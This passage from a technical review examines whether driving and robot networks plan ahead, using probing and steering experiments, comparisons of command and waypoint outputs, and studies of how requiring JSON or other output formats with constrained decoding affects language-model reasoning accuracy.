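In an early layer, each surrounding vehicle has its own list of 128 numbers. The researchers chose the square where they wanted the network to "expect" one of these vehicles at each future time. For each time, they took the direction in the hidden state that the probe had learned to associate with the chosen square. They averaged these directions, multiplied the average by an adjustable strength, and added the result to that vehicle's 128 numbers. They left the other vehicles' numbers alone, ran the later layers as usual, and used a probe to decode the car's own plan from a later layer.

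In most cases, the researchers placed another vehicle's predicted path across the car's own to see whether the car's plan would change to avoid it. In the others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one to see whether the plan would improve.

| Network | Plan adapted to a new prediction | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
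| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

All three totals are between 61% and 64%, so the networks that output actions and the one that outputs paths responded about equally often. They differed more in which changes they could make. The cloned policy took a new route in 20 of 23 cases that called for one but sped up in only 4 of 15, while SMART sped up in 13 of 18.

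These numbers count changes in the decoded plan. Jeon and colleagues don't report, even in their appendix of detailed results, whether the network's output action also changed. They also don't report letting an altered policy keep driving to see whether it avoided a crash, whereas Bush and colleagues watched where their agent walked. Jeon and colleagues' claim that correct predictions lead to safer trajectories is therefore about trajectories that a probe reads from the hidden states, and the network's final layers could ignore the part of the hidden state that the probe uses.

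The rate of about 60% is also hard to judge without a baseline. The Sokoban researchers compared their results with those from untrained probes. Jeon and colleagues show a few examples in which a randomly chosen square left the plan unchanged or made it worse, but they give no overall rate. The grid's 12.5-metre squares are also coarse. A lane is usually less than 4 metres wide, so a plan to change lanes could easily stay within one square and count as a failure.

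Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, did measure the final output, though in a different kind of network. They studied three transformers that forecast road users' paths from their past motion and a map. They collected hidden states for fast-moving and slow-moving road users and calculated the main direction in which the two groups differed. To change a forecast, they added a multiple of this "control vector" to the hidden states of a new example.

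The speed in the network's forecasts changed almost exactly in proportion to the multiple the researchers added, with a correlation of 0.99 over a range from half to one and a half times the normal speed. The forecasts also remained plausible. In one example, when the researchers increased the speed of a car that was about to turn right, the forecast switched to a different route that fitted the lanes.

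In a further test, researchers halved the future speeds in the test data to simulate more cautious driving. Adding the control vector for a 50% reduction cut the average error of the best forecast by almost two-thirds, without retraining.

This shows that a direction in the hidden state can control what a network outputs, which Jeon and colleagues did not show. It is weaker evidence that the network plans. Past speed is part of the input, so adding the vector may have the same effect as entering a higher past speed for the car. The vectors' names are also too specific. The vector for turning a "pedestrian" into a "vehicle" pointed within 11 degrees of the one for speed, so its main effect was probably to make things move faster.

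### Do action outputs favour the near future?

Jeon and colleagues found that SMART's gain in predicting other vehicles stayed level or rose slightly as the prediction horizon lengthened from one second to four, while the cloned policy's gain fell. They relate this to output format, suggesting that the two policies, "which directly output actions, tend to focus more on shorter-horizon signals."

This is plausible, because a policy that only has to choose the next action gets little direct benefit from knowing where another car will be in four seconds. But the comparison can't show that the output format is the cause, because the networks also differ in architecture and in how much history they receive. The reinforcement learning policy receives one time step, the cloned policy five and SMART eleven, and a longer history makes it easier to tell where a vehicle is heading.

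The difference in what training rewards is probably more important. SMART is trained to predict the motion of all the vehicles in a scene, so a probe for a neighbour's future position tests for something very close to what SMART already has to output. The two policies output only their own car's movement, and their training rewards a prediction about another vehicle only if it improves that movement. A policy that output a four-second path for its own car alone might encode no more information about other vehicles than these two do.

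Like a network that outputs actions, SMART covers a short stretch of time in each forward pass. *SMART* describes the model as working like a language model, computing only the next motion token for the upcoming frame and then continuing from there. If emitting one short movement at a time made a network focus on the near future, we would expect the same decline in SMART.

In the main text, Jeon and colleagues write that the reinforcement learning policy largely keeps its gain at longer horizons, which is true for up to 5,000 scenes. With 1,000 scenes, the gain for other vehicles was 0.073 at one second and 0.068 at four. With 10,000 scenes, it fell to 0.006 at three seconds and slightly below zero at four. The output format and input history were the same throughout, so they can't explain the decline unless training also played a part.

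The output format could still affect what the network learns to keep, but only after long training. Early on, a policy might retain many kinds of information about other vehicles, and only later discard whatever doesn't help it choose the next action. The appendix gives some support for this, as it describes the policy as increasingly prioritizing the near future. But the present results fit other explanations equally well. For instance, a policy that has become good at reacting to traffic at short notice may not need long predictions, whatever its output format.

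The policy's information about its own future did not fade the same way. With 10,000 scenes, its four-second gain had vanished for other vehicles but was 0.277 for its own position, higher than at any smaller scale except 500 scenes. An action output evidently doesn't confine a network's hidden states to the next action, though these policies lack information about where other vehicles will be several seconds ahead.

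## Driving and robot networks given a different output

Researchers have to build driving networks with different outputs and compare them to find out whether a network would compute more if it had to output something longer than its next action.

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues wrote in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) that a network that outputs waypoints instead of momentary steering and acceleration commands is "forced to plan ahead", but they cited no experiment for this. The claim is trivially true in that a network can't output the car's position two seconds ahead without estimating it. But the estimate need not involve a plan, as Li and colleagues found when VAD's paths got only slightly worse without camera images.

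Waypoints might also raise driving scores for reasons unrelated to planning. A separate controller works out the steering and pedals, so the network's task is easier. Each training example also contains more information, since eight future positions describe what the driver was doing more fully than one command does.

### Commands against waypoints

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, trained two networks for the CARLA simulator with the same settings except for the final stage and its matching training score. Both received a camera image, the car's speed and navigation instructions. One produced the current steering, throttle and brake commands. The other produced waypoints one after another, and two simple feedback controllers turned the waypoints into commands.

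The driving score in the table is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction.

| | Commands | Waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 32.5 ± 2.2 | 28.3 ± 3.0 |
| Collisions with vehicles, per km | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Collisions with fixed objects, per km | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Times off the road, per km | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Times stuck, per km | 0.41 | 0.77 |

The waypoint network hit fewer vehicles, as we would expect if it looked further ahead, but did worse on everything else. About 64% of its collisions with fixed objects happened in turns, compared with 10% for the command network. Wu and colleagues think the simple controllers probably followed the waypoints badly in turns. If so, the overall score is weak evidence of how well the network planned.

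They attribute the command network's extra collisions with vehicles to its focus on the present moment, which makes it react late. This fits the suggestion by Jeon and colleagues that action outputs favour the near future. But neither group measured when an otherwise identical waypoint network would have detected the same danger. The two networks' run-time computation also differed, because the waypoint network had an extra recurrent stage that produced its points in sequence.

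In a second experiment, which is more informative about training, Wu and colleagues kept commands as the output and added other predictions for the network to learn. Its score rose from 32.5 to 35.0 when it also learned to predict a trajectory, which is within the variation between runs, and to 42.9 when it also learned to predict its own commands for several future moments.

To predict those later commands, a recurrent module uses the current hidden state and command to compute the next hidden state, then repeats the step. The researchers compare it to a coarse simulator. The network computes its immediate command before the module takes its first step, and the later states never feed back into that command. So although the design resembles planning with latent thoughts, the simulated future can't have guided the car at run time. The gain of about eight points must come from training, when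 the extra predictions changed what the shared layers learned.

The complete system blends the commands from both outputs and scores 57.0. It gives the direct commands more weight in turns and the waypoints more weight elsewhere, to exploit the strengths of each. However, Wu and colleagues got comparable scores when they reversed the weights, so much of the benefit may come from averaging two imperfect sets of commands.

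### Three ways to describe the same drive

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) compared outputs more thoroughly, though all of them were some form of path. The network is a small transformer that drives in CARLA. It receives a list of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights instead of camera images, so mistakes in perception can't explain its failures.

The first output was eight waypoints at quarter-second intervals, which determined both steering and speed. The second used 20 points equally spaced along the intended path for steering, plus one target speed. The third used the same kind of path points for steering and the eight timed waypoints for speed.

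The researchers combined each output with three ways of generating the points. In the oldest method, a small recurrent network produces the points one by one from a single hidden state. In the other two, the transformer has a separate token for each point, and either a recurrent network or one simple multiplication turns these tokens into coordinates. They trained every combination three times from different random starting weights. The table shows the average driving score, normalised to suit long routes, and how much it varied across the three runs.

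| How the network generates points | Timed waypoints | Path points and target speed | Path points and timed waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, recurrent | 7.4 ± 2.1 | 21.8 ± 2.2 | 20.0 ± 4.0 |
| One token per point, recurrent | 11.3 ± 1.9 | 10.2 ± 4.3 | 24.0 ± 10.5 |
| One token per point, multiplication | 8.1 ± 6.5 | 21.3 ± 8.3 | 28.6 ± 2.9 |
| Average | 8.9 | 17.8 | 24.2 |

Even the best combination scores less than half of the 61.6 achieved by the rule-based program that the network learned to copy. Still, adding path points to the timed waypoints in the output at least doubled the score with every generation method.

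On average, the second output scored twice as high as timed waypoints, even though it contains the least information about the future. Its path points have no times, and a single target speed doesn't show where the car will be in two seconds. If waypoints helped by forcing the network to predict the car's future position, we would expect this output to score lower than timed waypoints.

Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to a steadier training signal for steering. While the expert waits at a red light, all eight timed waypoints fall on the same spot and don't show where the road goes, but points spaced along the path still do. Separating steering from speed also means that uncertainty about when to move off doesn't make the steering less precise. With the multiplication method, switching to path points and a target speed reduced the rate of collisions with fixed objects from 0.27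 to 0.10.

The evidence for better planning comes from the change from the second output to the third. With the multiplication method, the rate of collisions with vehicles fell from 0.59 to 0.40, and the researchers suggest that timed waypoints help the network identify critical situations earlier. This is possible, but the overall score fell slightly with the oldest method of generation and varied a lot between training runs with the other two. The speed controller also uses only the distance between the third and fourth waypoints, which are 0.75 and 1 second ahead, so the later waypoints don't directly affect the pedals. They could help during training, or their tokens could influence the others inside the transformer, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

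Each of the nine combinations learned its own weights, and some had more tokens to compute with at run time. The extra tokens can't fully explain the differences in score, because path points nearly tripled the score even when the network generated its points from a single hidden state. None of the combinations output steering and pedal commands directly, so the study is only an indirect test of the survey's claim.

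### A plan on paper

The best version of PlanT 2.0 outputs 28 points each time it runs. Gerstenecker and colleagues altered the traffic scenes by hand to test how much the network understood. When they moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite one, the network still planned a swerve, as if its own lane were blocked. When they left the warning sign but removed the cones behind it, the network planned to drive straight on. It had evidently learned to respond to cones with a standard manoeuvre.

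Another test involved overtaking an obstacle while other cars were approaching. The researchers turned the car towards the opposite lane, a few degrees at a time. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the network's planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, despite the oncoming traffic. In the training data, the expert began to turn only when the road was clear, so an angled car was a reliable sign that it was safe to go. The network relies on the car's angle as a record of an earlier decision instead of responding to the current traffic.

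In one scenario, where a parked car pulls out and the expert has to brake, waypoints do seem to have made the network look ahead. Because the waypoints cover two seconds, training examples recorded just before the parked car moves already contain the braking. The network learned to recognise the arrangement of parked cars and slow down in advance. This did not help, because the simulator releases the parked car according to the approaching car's speed, so slowing early made the parked car pull out later than in any training example. When the researchers placed the parked car less than six metres away, the network planned to drive on at 36 kilometres an hour, which would cause a collision.

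Waypoints can also be ambiguous between what the car should do and what it will probably do. PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive the car's speed as an input. As the researchers raised the speed limit in a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian, apparently because the network inferred that the car was travelling faster and would need longer to stop. A slow car could therefore keep rolling, or accelerate, to match the braking pattern the network had learned.

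Waypoints would have advantages even if they did not improve the network's planning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, explains that trajectories have become the dominant output in research partly because software can check them for collisions before the car follows them. Trajectories are also easier to score against recorded driving, since the same steering command has different consequences at different speeds.

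### Written facts and the path chosen

Some newer driving models also produce text, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, which outputs written reasoning together with a trajectory. The written tokens could give such a model extra steps of computation, but only if they affect the trajectory. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar et al., 2026) cites a study by Feng and colleagues in which small changes to the camera images altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its stated reasons stayed the same. It also cites work by Song and colleagues, who found that the reasoning a driving model learns does not always shape its plan.

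If the same text can accompany both a safe path and a crash, the text doesn't determine the path, though it might still contribute to it. Any contribution is hard to measure inside a model that learned to write and drive together, so Jain and colleagues separated the writing from the driving.

The planner, Drive-JEPA, proposes 32 paths for the next four seconds, scores them and picks the best. The researchers froze its weights, then trained a separate vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to fill in a fact sheet about each scene. The sheet includes the colour of the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the *free distance*, which is how far the car can go before it has to stop. The model's estimate of the free distance was within two metres of the true value in 72% of real scenes that required a stop. On real images, the model missed about a third of the red lights.

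A fixed rule compares each path with the fact sheet and removes any that conflict with it, such as a path that crosses the stop line at a red light. The system then selects the remaining path that the planner ranked highest, or keeps the planner's original choice if no paths remain. The written facts therefore affect the car at run time, but the planner computes the same paths and scores as before.

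The researchers tested this on navhard, a benchmark of 225 groups of scenes that includes simulated situations the planner's own driving could lead to. Its score combines safety checks with progress and comfort. Overruling the planner's first choice in certain scenes might help even if the facts were irrelevant, so each version of the fact check had a control that switched to the planner's next-best path in the same scenes without consulting any facts.

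| Facts used in the check | Score | Gain over the frozen planner | Margin over the control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | – | – |
| The model's own facts | 43.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Exact facts from maps and annotations | 45.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

The 3.6-point margin is good evidence that correct facts about a scene can improve the choice of path. The evidence that the model's own facts do so is weaker, because their margin might be zero. In the 1,221 scenes where the model's facts changed the path, the simulator confirmed the stated reason only 40% of the time. An extra round of training made the model more accurate on several kinds of fact, but the gain from the check fell from 2.4 points to 1.2.

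Jain and colleagues also gave the facts to two learned components, without restricting how they used them. One re-ranked the planner's 32 paths. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of the scenes, so it was using them, but it scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without. The other was a retrained version of the planner's scoring stage, which scored 39.4 with the facts and 40.8 without. Both differences could be due to chance, and all four scores are below the unmodified planner's, so a better design might still benefit from the facts. But the re-ranker's result is a warning about interventions in general, because information can influence a network's output without improving it.

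### Ten points without any facts

In a separate set-up, the researchers raised the navhard score from 41.2 to 51.8 using two parts that do not take the fact sheet as input. The first, a path scorer, brought the score to 50.7. It predicts how the simulator would score each path and chooses among the planner's 32 proposals and 256 standard paths. The second, a memory, adjusts the speed along the chosen path so that the new plan continues the previous one.

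The planner's weights never changed, so this gain can't come from the planner learning to plan better. Part of the gain may come from good paths that Drive-JEPA already proposed but failed to choose, much as Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's second output often ranked the correct move above the one Leela played. But the path scorer also added its own training and many more paths, and the reported steps don't separate the effects of these additions from the value of the original 32 paths.

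The researchers then added the model's facts to this stronger system, using them to limit how far the chosen path could go. The navhard score rose by 0.3 points to 52.2, which is within the noise. On navtest, a larger set of mostly easier scenes, the score fell from 90.2 to 88.2. Using free distances from other scenes reduced the navhard score to 48.6, so the sheet's contents did affect the result.

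The limit mainly helped where the frozen planner was already failing. It raised the score by 3.7 points on 344 such scenes in navtest and lowered it by 2.1 points on the rest. On the difficult scenes, facts from the wrong scene worked about as well as the right ones. A car about to make a serious mistake probably benefits from stopping sooner, even if the facts that prompt the stop are wrong.

### Robots that reason only during training

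Robot models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can train a model to write out its reasoning and then stop it from doing so. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) introduced models that write a plan, the next subtask and the positions of relevant objects before each action. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* tests possible explanations for why such models do better.

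One version learned to write reasoning first, then learned to produce actions. Another, trained with "reasoning dropout", saw some examples with reasoning before the action and some without, so it could act with or without writing reasoning. Neither wrote any reasoning at run time in the results below. Another version received 100 to 300 empty tokens, another term for filler tokens. The table shows how often each version completed its task.

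| Version | Simulated tasks | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Learned actions only | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Learned reasoning first, then actions | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning dropout, writing switched off | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Writes its reasoning before acting | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Empty tokens | 63.4–63.9% | Not tested |

In simulation, nearly all of the benefit came from what the network learned, and it did just as well without writing out any steps. The researchers suspect that the 90 simulated tasks were so similar that the network could learn the reasoning during training.

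On the real robot, where the tasks varied more, writing out the reasoning at run time seems to have helped. The version that did so succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the one with the writing switched off. With around 110 trials for each version, a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the writing, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Writing out object positions and movements could plausibly prevent such mistakes.

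Even so, the version that learned reasoning first gained 19 of the 27 points that separate the plain version from the one that writes its reasoning, while producing only actions at run time. Writing the reasoning also makes the model slower. It chooses about one action per second on a powerful data-centre chip, while versions that don't write choose three or four per second on a consumer graphics card.

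The empty tokens made performance worse. The researchers conclude that a lack of computing power inside the network is probably not what limits these robots. This seems right for the simulated tasks, since reasoning dropout did as well without any extra tokens. For the real robot, the conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the researchers didn't test empty tokens there. The failure of empty tokens also can't rule out a shortage of serial depth, because empty tokens don't add any.

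### How action training changes the rest of the network

An action output can also affect a network's other abilities during training. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robots built on a vision-language model that has already learned a great deal from text and images on the web. Engineers attach an *action expert*, a smaller set of weights that uses the larger model's hidden states to refine random numbers into a short sequence of precise movements.

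The action expert's weights are random when training begins. The usual method uses errors in its movements to adjust the whole network, including the part that processes language. Driess and colleagues report that this slows training and damages the robot's ability to follow instructions, presumably because the early adjustments are mostly noise. In their example, a robot called π0 is told to put a spoon in a bin and picks up a piece of rubbish instead.

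A robot that outputs its movements as tokens, like a language model, avoids the problem because it needs no new module. The related model π0-FAST works this way and eventually picks up the spoon. But it takes about three-quarters of a second to produce one second of movement, and rounding movements to a limited set of tokens makes them less precise.

The researchers' solution uses both outputs. During training, the large model learns to predict actions as tokens, while the action expert learns to produce continuous movements. Training the action expert doesn't adjust the large model. At run time, only the action expert produces the movements. The researchers report that the resulting robot follows the instruction, acts quickly and needs less training. Robots trained with the large model frozen never succeeded at the task, because the large model had to learn something about movement, which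 it did by predicting action tokens.

At run time, this robot and π0 both produce continuous movements with an action expert, so the difference in how well they follow instructions comes from what they learned. This result also complicates the claim in *DriveVLA-W0* that action signals are too sparse for a large model to learn much from, because the same movements that did harm through an untrained module were useful for training when the model predicted them as tokens.

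*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) takes the opposite approach, letting adjustments from the action module reach the vision-language model. This is meant to make the vision-language model's hidden states more sensitive to actions. The design also includes several other changes, such as written reasoning that the robot can skip at run time, so the results don't show whether blocking the adjustments is better. Testing this would require comparing two versions of the same model that differ only in whether the adjustments are blocked.

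## The same language model asked for a different format

Each of those driving and robot networks had its own weights, so training could explain much of the difference between them. With a language model, researchers can keep the weights fixed and change only the request. Most experiments of this kind compare ordinary prose with JSON, which labels each piece of data. A model asked to join the last letters of the names Ian, Peter, Bernard and Stephen might write a sentence that ends in "NRDN" or output {"answer": "NRDN"}. Companies that build software on language models often require JSON so that a program can find the answer without searching through a paragraph.

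### The dispute over JSON

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave five models three reasoning tasks: school mathematics, joining the last letters of words, and keeping track of objects as people swap them. They asked for answers in prose or in a fixed notation such as JSON, and averaged the results over nine versions of each prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the tasks.

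| Model | Mathematics, prose | Mathematics, JSON | Last letters, prose | Last letters, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 70.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 56.7 | 25.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 57.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 | 84.2 | 56.8 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 65.4 | 77.0 |

"Let Me Speak Freely?" concludes that format restrictions significantly reduce reasoning ability, and that stricter ones generally reduce it more. It also reports that JSON often helped with classification. When Gemini 1.5 Flash chose a diagnosis from 49 diseases, its accuracy rose from 41.6% in prose to 60.3% in JSON, perhaps because the format kept it to the listed options.

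Some of the losses on reasoning tasks came from failures to parse the model's answers. Claude 3 Haiku seems to have lost 63 points on mathematics, but about 60% of its JSON responses to those questions contained parsing errors. When the researchers asked for JSON without prescribing the fields, it scored 87.0%. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors are not the main cause overall. That holds for LLaMA 3 8B on the last-letters task, where the score fell by 42 points even though only 0.15% of JSON responses failed to parse.

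The lowest scores came from JSON mode, a setting that makes a model return valid JSON. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.8% on the last letters task in this mode. The researchers found that every response put the answer before the reason, as in {"answer": "NRDN", "reason": "The last letter of Ian is N…"}.

By the time the model writes that the last letter of Ian is N, it has already given its answer and can't revise it, so the reasoning field only holds a justification. The model has lost the written reasoning that would have come before its answer, and putting the reasoning field first should restore it. The response still has both fields and still parses, so a reader who saw only the scores would blame JSON for the worse performance. Tam and colleagues noticed this problem themselves, but their JSON-mode scores on this task still don't measure a format effect.

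Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. One of the JSON-mode prompts he examined for LLaMA 3 8B included the instruction to "use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the required fields. He also objected to the researchers' use of Claude 3 Haiku to extract answers from prose. Kurt scored one file of their recorded responses in three ways. The share marked correct was 35% with a strict text-matching rule, 57% with Claude and 61% with a more flexible set of rules. The scoring method alone therefore changed the result by 26 percentage points, about as much as LLaMA 3 8B had lost on mathematics.

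Kurt then reran the three tasks with better prompts and a reasoning field before the answer. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated his work and added a second model. Each cell in the table gives the score without enforcement, followed by the score when software forced the model to follow the format.

| Run | Mathematics | Last letters | Shuffled objects |
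|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B, Kurt | 77 / 78 | 73 / 77 | 41 / 44 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, Castillo | 80 / 79 | 74 / 78 | 43 / 44 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no worked examples, Castillo | 94 / 93 | 87 / 87 | 95 / 90 |
| GPT-4o-mini, three worked examples, Castillo | 94 / 93 | 92 / 93 | 93 / 66 |

Kurt concluded that structured output improves performance, but the gains are small. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so the rise from 73% to 77% comes from six more correct answers. Castillo also pointed out that on two of the tasks, the prompts for the unenforced condition had asked for JSON too. Kurt had therefore compared requested JSON with enforced JSON, while Tam and colleagues had compared JSON with prose. Kurt's results show that enforcement didn't reduce LLaMA 3 8B's performance, but they don't show whether asking for JSON does.

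Castillo changed the unenforced prompts to ask for plain text, and LLaMA 3 8B still lost almost nothing. GPT-4o-mini did about equally well in both formats on mathematics and last letters but worse in JSON on shuffled objects. Adding three worked examples widened that gap from 5 points to 27, and he couldn't close it with other prompts. He doesn't report how much reasoning the model wrote out in each format, so the gap could come from the format itself or, again, from lost reasoning.

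### How constrained decoding works

The software that enforces a format uses constrained decoding. It has a grammar, which is a set of rules for valid output, and at each step it blocks every token that would break the rules. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give a formula for this, which we can write as

*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · *v*(*x*) / *Z*.

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives token *x*, and *v*(*x*) is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

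Suppose a user asks a hard yes-or-no question. The model gives a probability of 0.90 to "Let", the start of "Let me work this out", 0.06 to "yes" and 0.04 to "no". If the grammar allows only "yes" and "no", then *Z* is 0.10. The probability of "Let" becomes 0, the probability of "yes" becomes 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6, and the probability of "no" becomes 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4. The model has to answer immediately, although without the grammar it would have started by working through the question nine times out of ten.

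The software blocks tokens only after the last layer has produced its scores, so the forward pass that scored "Let" at 0.90 is the same with or without the grammar. Constrained decoding affects the model's computation only through the token the model reads next. If the grammar forces "yes" instead of "Let", the model has answered before it could work through the problem in writing.

Blocking tokens one at a time can also change which answer is more likely. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.04, and the grammar requires a full stop after either answer. The model gives the full stop a probability of only 0.1 after "yes", because it would usually continue with "yes, but", and 0.9 after "no". The whole output "yes." therefore has a probability of 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006, and "no." has 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, which makes "no." six times as likely. Constrained decoding still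 picks "yes" 60% of the time, because it chooses the answer without accounting for the full stop's probability. Sampling valid outputs in proportion to the model's own probabilities would usually take far too much computation, so researchers have developed methods that approximate it.

### A grammar that allows only final answers

A grammar that leaves no room for working limits which problems a model can solve. Lee and colleagues credit *CRANE* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) with proving that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, without reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in TC0, the class that a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve. A finite set of outputs has a maximum length, so the model makes at most a fixed number of forward passes, however long the question is. If the usual conjecture about TC0 is true, such a model can't solve the five-ball puzzle for lists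 of every length.

*CRANE* also proposes a remedy, which *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) summarises as adding rules to the grammar that permit reasoning. The model can then write freely before the answer, and only the answer has to follow a strict format. The theorem is therefore not an argument against JSON in general, since a JSON object can begin with a text field of any length. A limit on that field matters in principle, because by the same argument no fixed limit is enough for inputs of every length. Kurt allowed 250 characters of reasoning, which is plenty for four names.

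### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Researchers had mostly blamed constrained decoding for the losses under JSON and tried to improve that method. Lee and colleagues tested whether it was the main cause, using six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion weights and four closed models. They asked each model to answer in free prose and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, on competition mathematics, graduate science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks. On the reasoning tasks, the required structure put a reasoning section before the answer, which avoided the field-order problem seen with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

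The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the prompt doesn't mention a format. In the second, it asks for one and includes the grammar, two examples or both. The third uses the same prompt as the second, but software also enforces the grammar. The difference between the first and second conditions measures the effect of asking for a format, and the difference between the second and third measures the effect of constrained decoding alone. The table gives the averages for the open-weight models on the three reasoning tasks.

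| Condition | Correct answers | Validly formatted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 61.5% | – |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% |

With the fullest prompt, which included the grammar and the examples, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it when the researchers only asked for the format. Enforcement can still add to the loss. On mathematics in JSON, Qwen3 8B lost 9.1 points when it was only asked for the format and 15.6 when the software also enforced it.

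Counting the enforced and unenforced versions separately gives 144 combinations for the open-weight models. Lee and colleagues found significant losses in 72 of them and significant gains in 4. If format had no effect, we would expect about seven significant results by chance, split between losses and gains, so chance could explain the four gains but not the 72 losses. Forty of the losses were in mathematics and 26 in logic puzzles. The science test showed few significant effects, but it has only 198 questions, compared with 500 in each of the others, so small losses are harder to detect.

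The researchers also checked their scoring, which had been a weak point in the earlier dispute. The average loss in mathematics was 10.1 points when their first program read the answers, but 6.6 when a language model judged whether each answer was equivalent to the correct one. About a third of the apparent loss came from correct answers that the program failed to recognise.

In about 110,000 pairs of responses to the same question, 71% of the structured responses were shorter than the free ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers were least likely to become wrong when both responses were about the same length, but more than 40% became wrong when the format had shortened or lengthened the response the most. This is only a correlation, and some answers would have changed anyway because the researchers sampled tokens at random. Still, it suggests that much of the loss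 comes from the model writing less of its reasoning, even though the format leaves room for it.

The format request also hurt writing. When the researchers asked Qwen3 8B to write in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents, the quality score of its writing fell from 51.5% to 37.8%. A language model had scored the texts, and the markup itself might have lowered the scores, so the researchers removed it and had the model score the prose again. The score was still 10 points lower than for prose written without a format request.

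### Reasoning first and formatting second

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of separating the reasoning from the formatting. In the first, the model answered without being told about a format, then converted its answer into the required format in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The second method turned on the model's thinking mode, in which it writes its reasoning in a separate scratchpad before its visible response. This improved results in 43 comparisons and worsened them in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points, but it did not help with the writing tasks.

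The weights are the same in all of these tests, so the models had not lost the ability to solve the problems. But part of the recovery may come from the extra call rather than from removing the format. With two calls, Qwen3 8B scored 7 points higher on the science questions than it did in free prose. Copying an answer into a new format can't make it more accurate, so the second call probably supplied or changed some answers.

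Among the closed models, only the oldest lost accuracy when the researchers just asked for a format. The table shows the average change from free prose, in points.

| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The three newer models show that asking for structured output doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Their makers may have trained them on such requests, but outsiders can't check this. Two of them, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, did better on logic puzzles when they had to use a format. The researchers think the template helped the models apply the clues more reliably.

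GPT-5.4 nano did much worse when software enforced any format except JSON. Its score on mathematics in XML fell by 59 points. Its responses shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." On the same XML prompt with enforcement, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had optimised the newer model's structured output for JSON and that this did not carry over to other grammars. Constrained decoding caused most of the drop in accuracy here, although its average effect across the open-weight models was small.

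### Two studies that seem to disagree

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, report that format had no causal effect on GPT-4o's answers in 43 of 48 scenarios. They tested eight tasks with JSON, XML and YAML, each with a reasoning field and an answer field, and repeated the tests with several versions of the system prompt. The 48 scenarios are only 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two significance thresholds, 0.05 and 0.1.

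Their results do confirm the count of 43. The other five scenarios come from three combinations. GPT-4o got slightly worse at tracking shuffled objects in JSON, falling from 99.2% to 96.5%. In YAML, it got better at joining last letters but slightly worse at a programming task, though the programming result was significant only at the looser threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.05, two of the 24 combinations showed an effect, and chance alone would produce about one.

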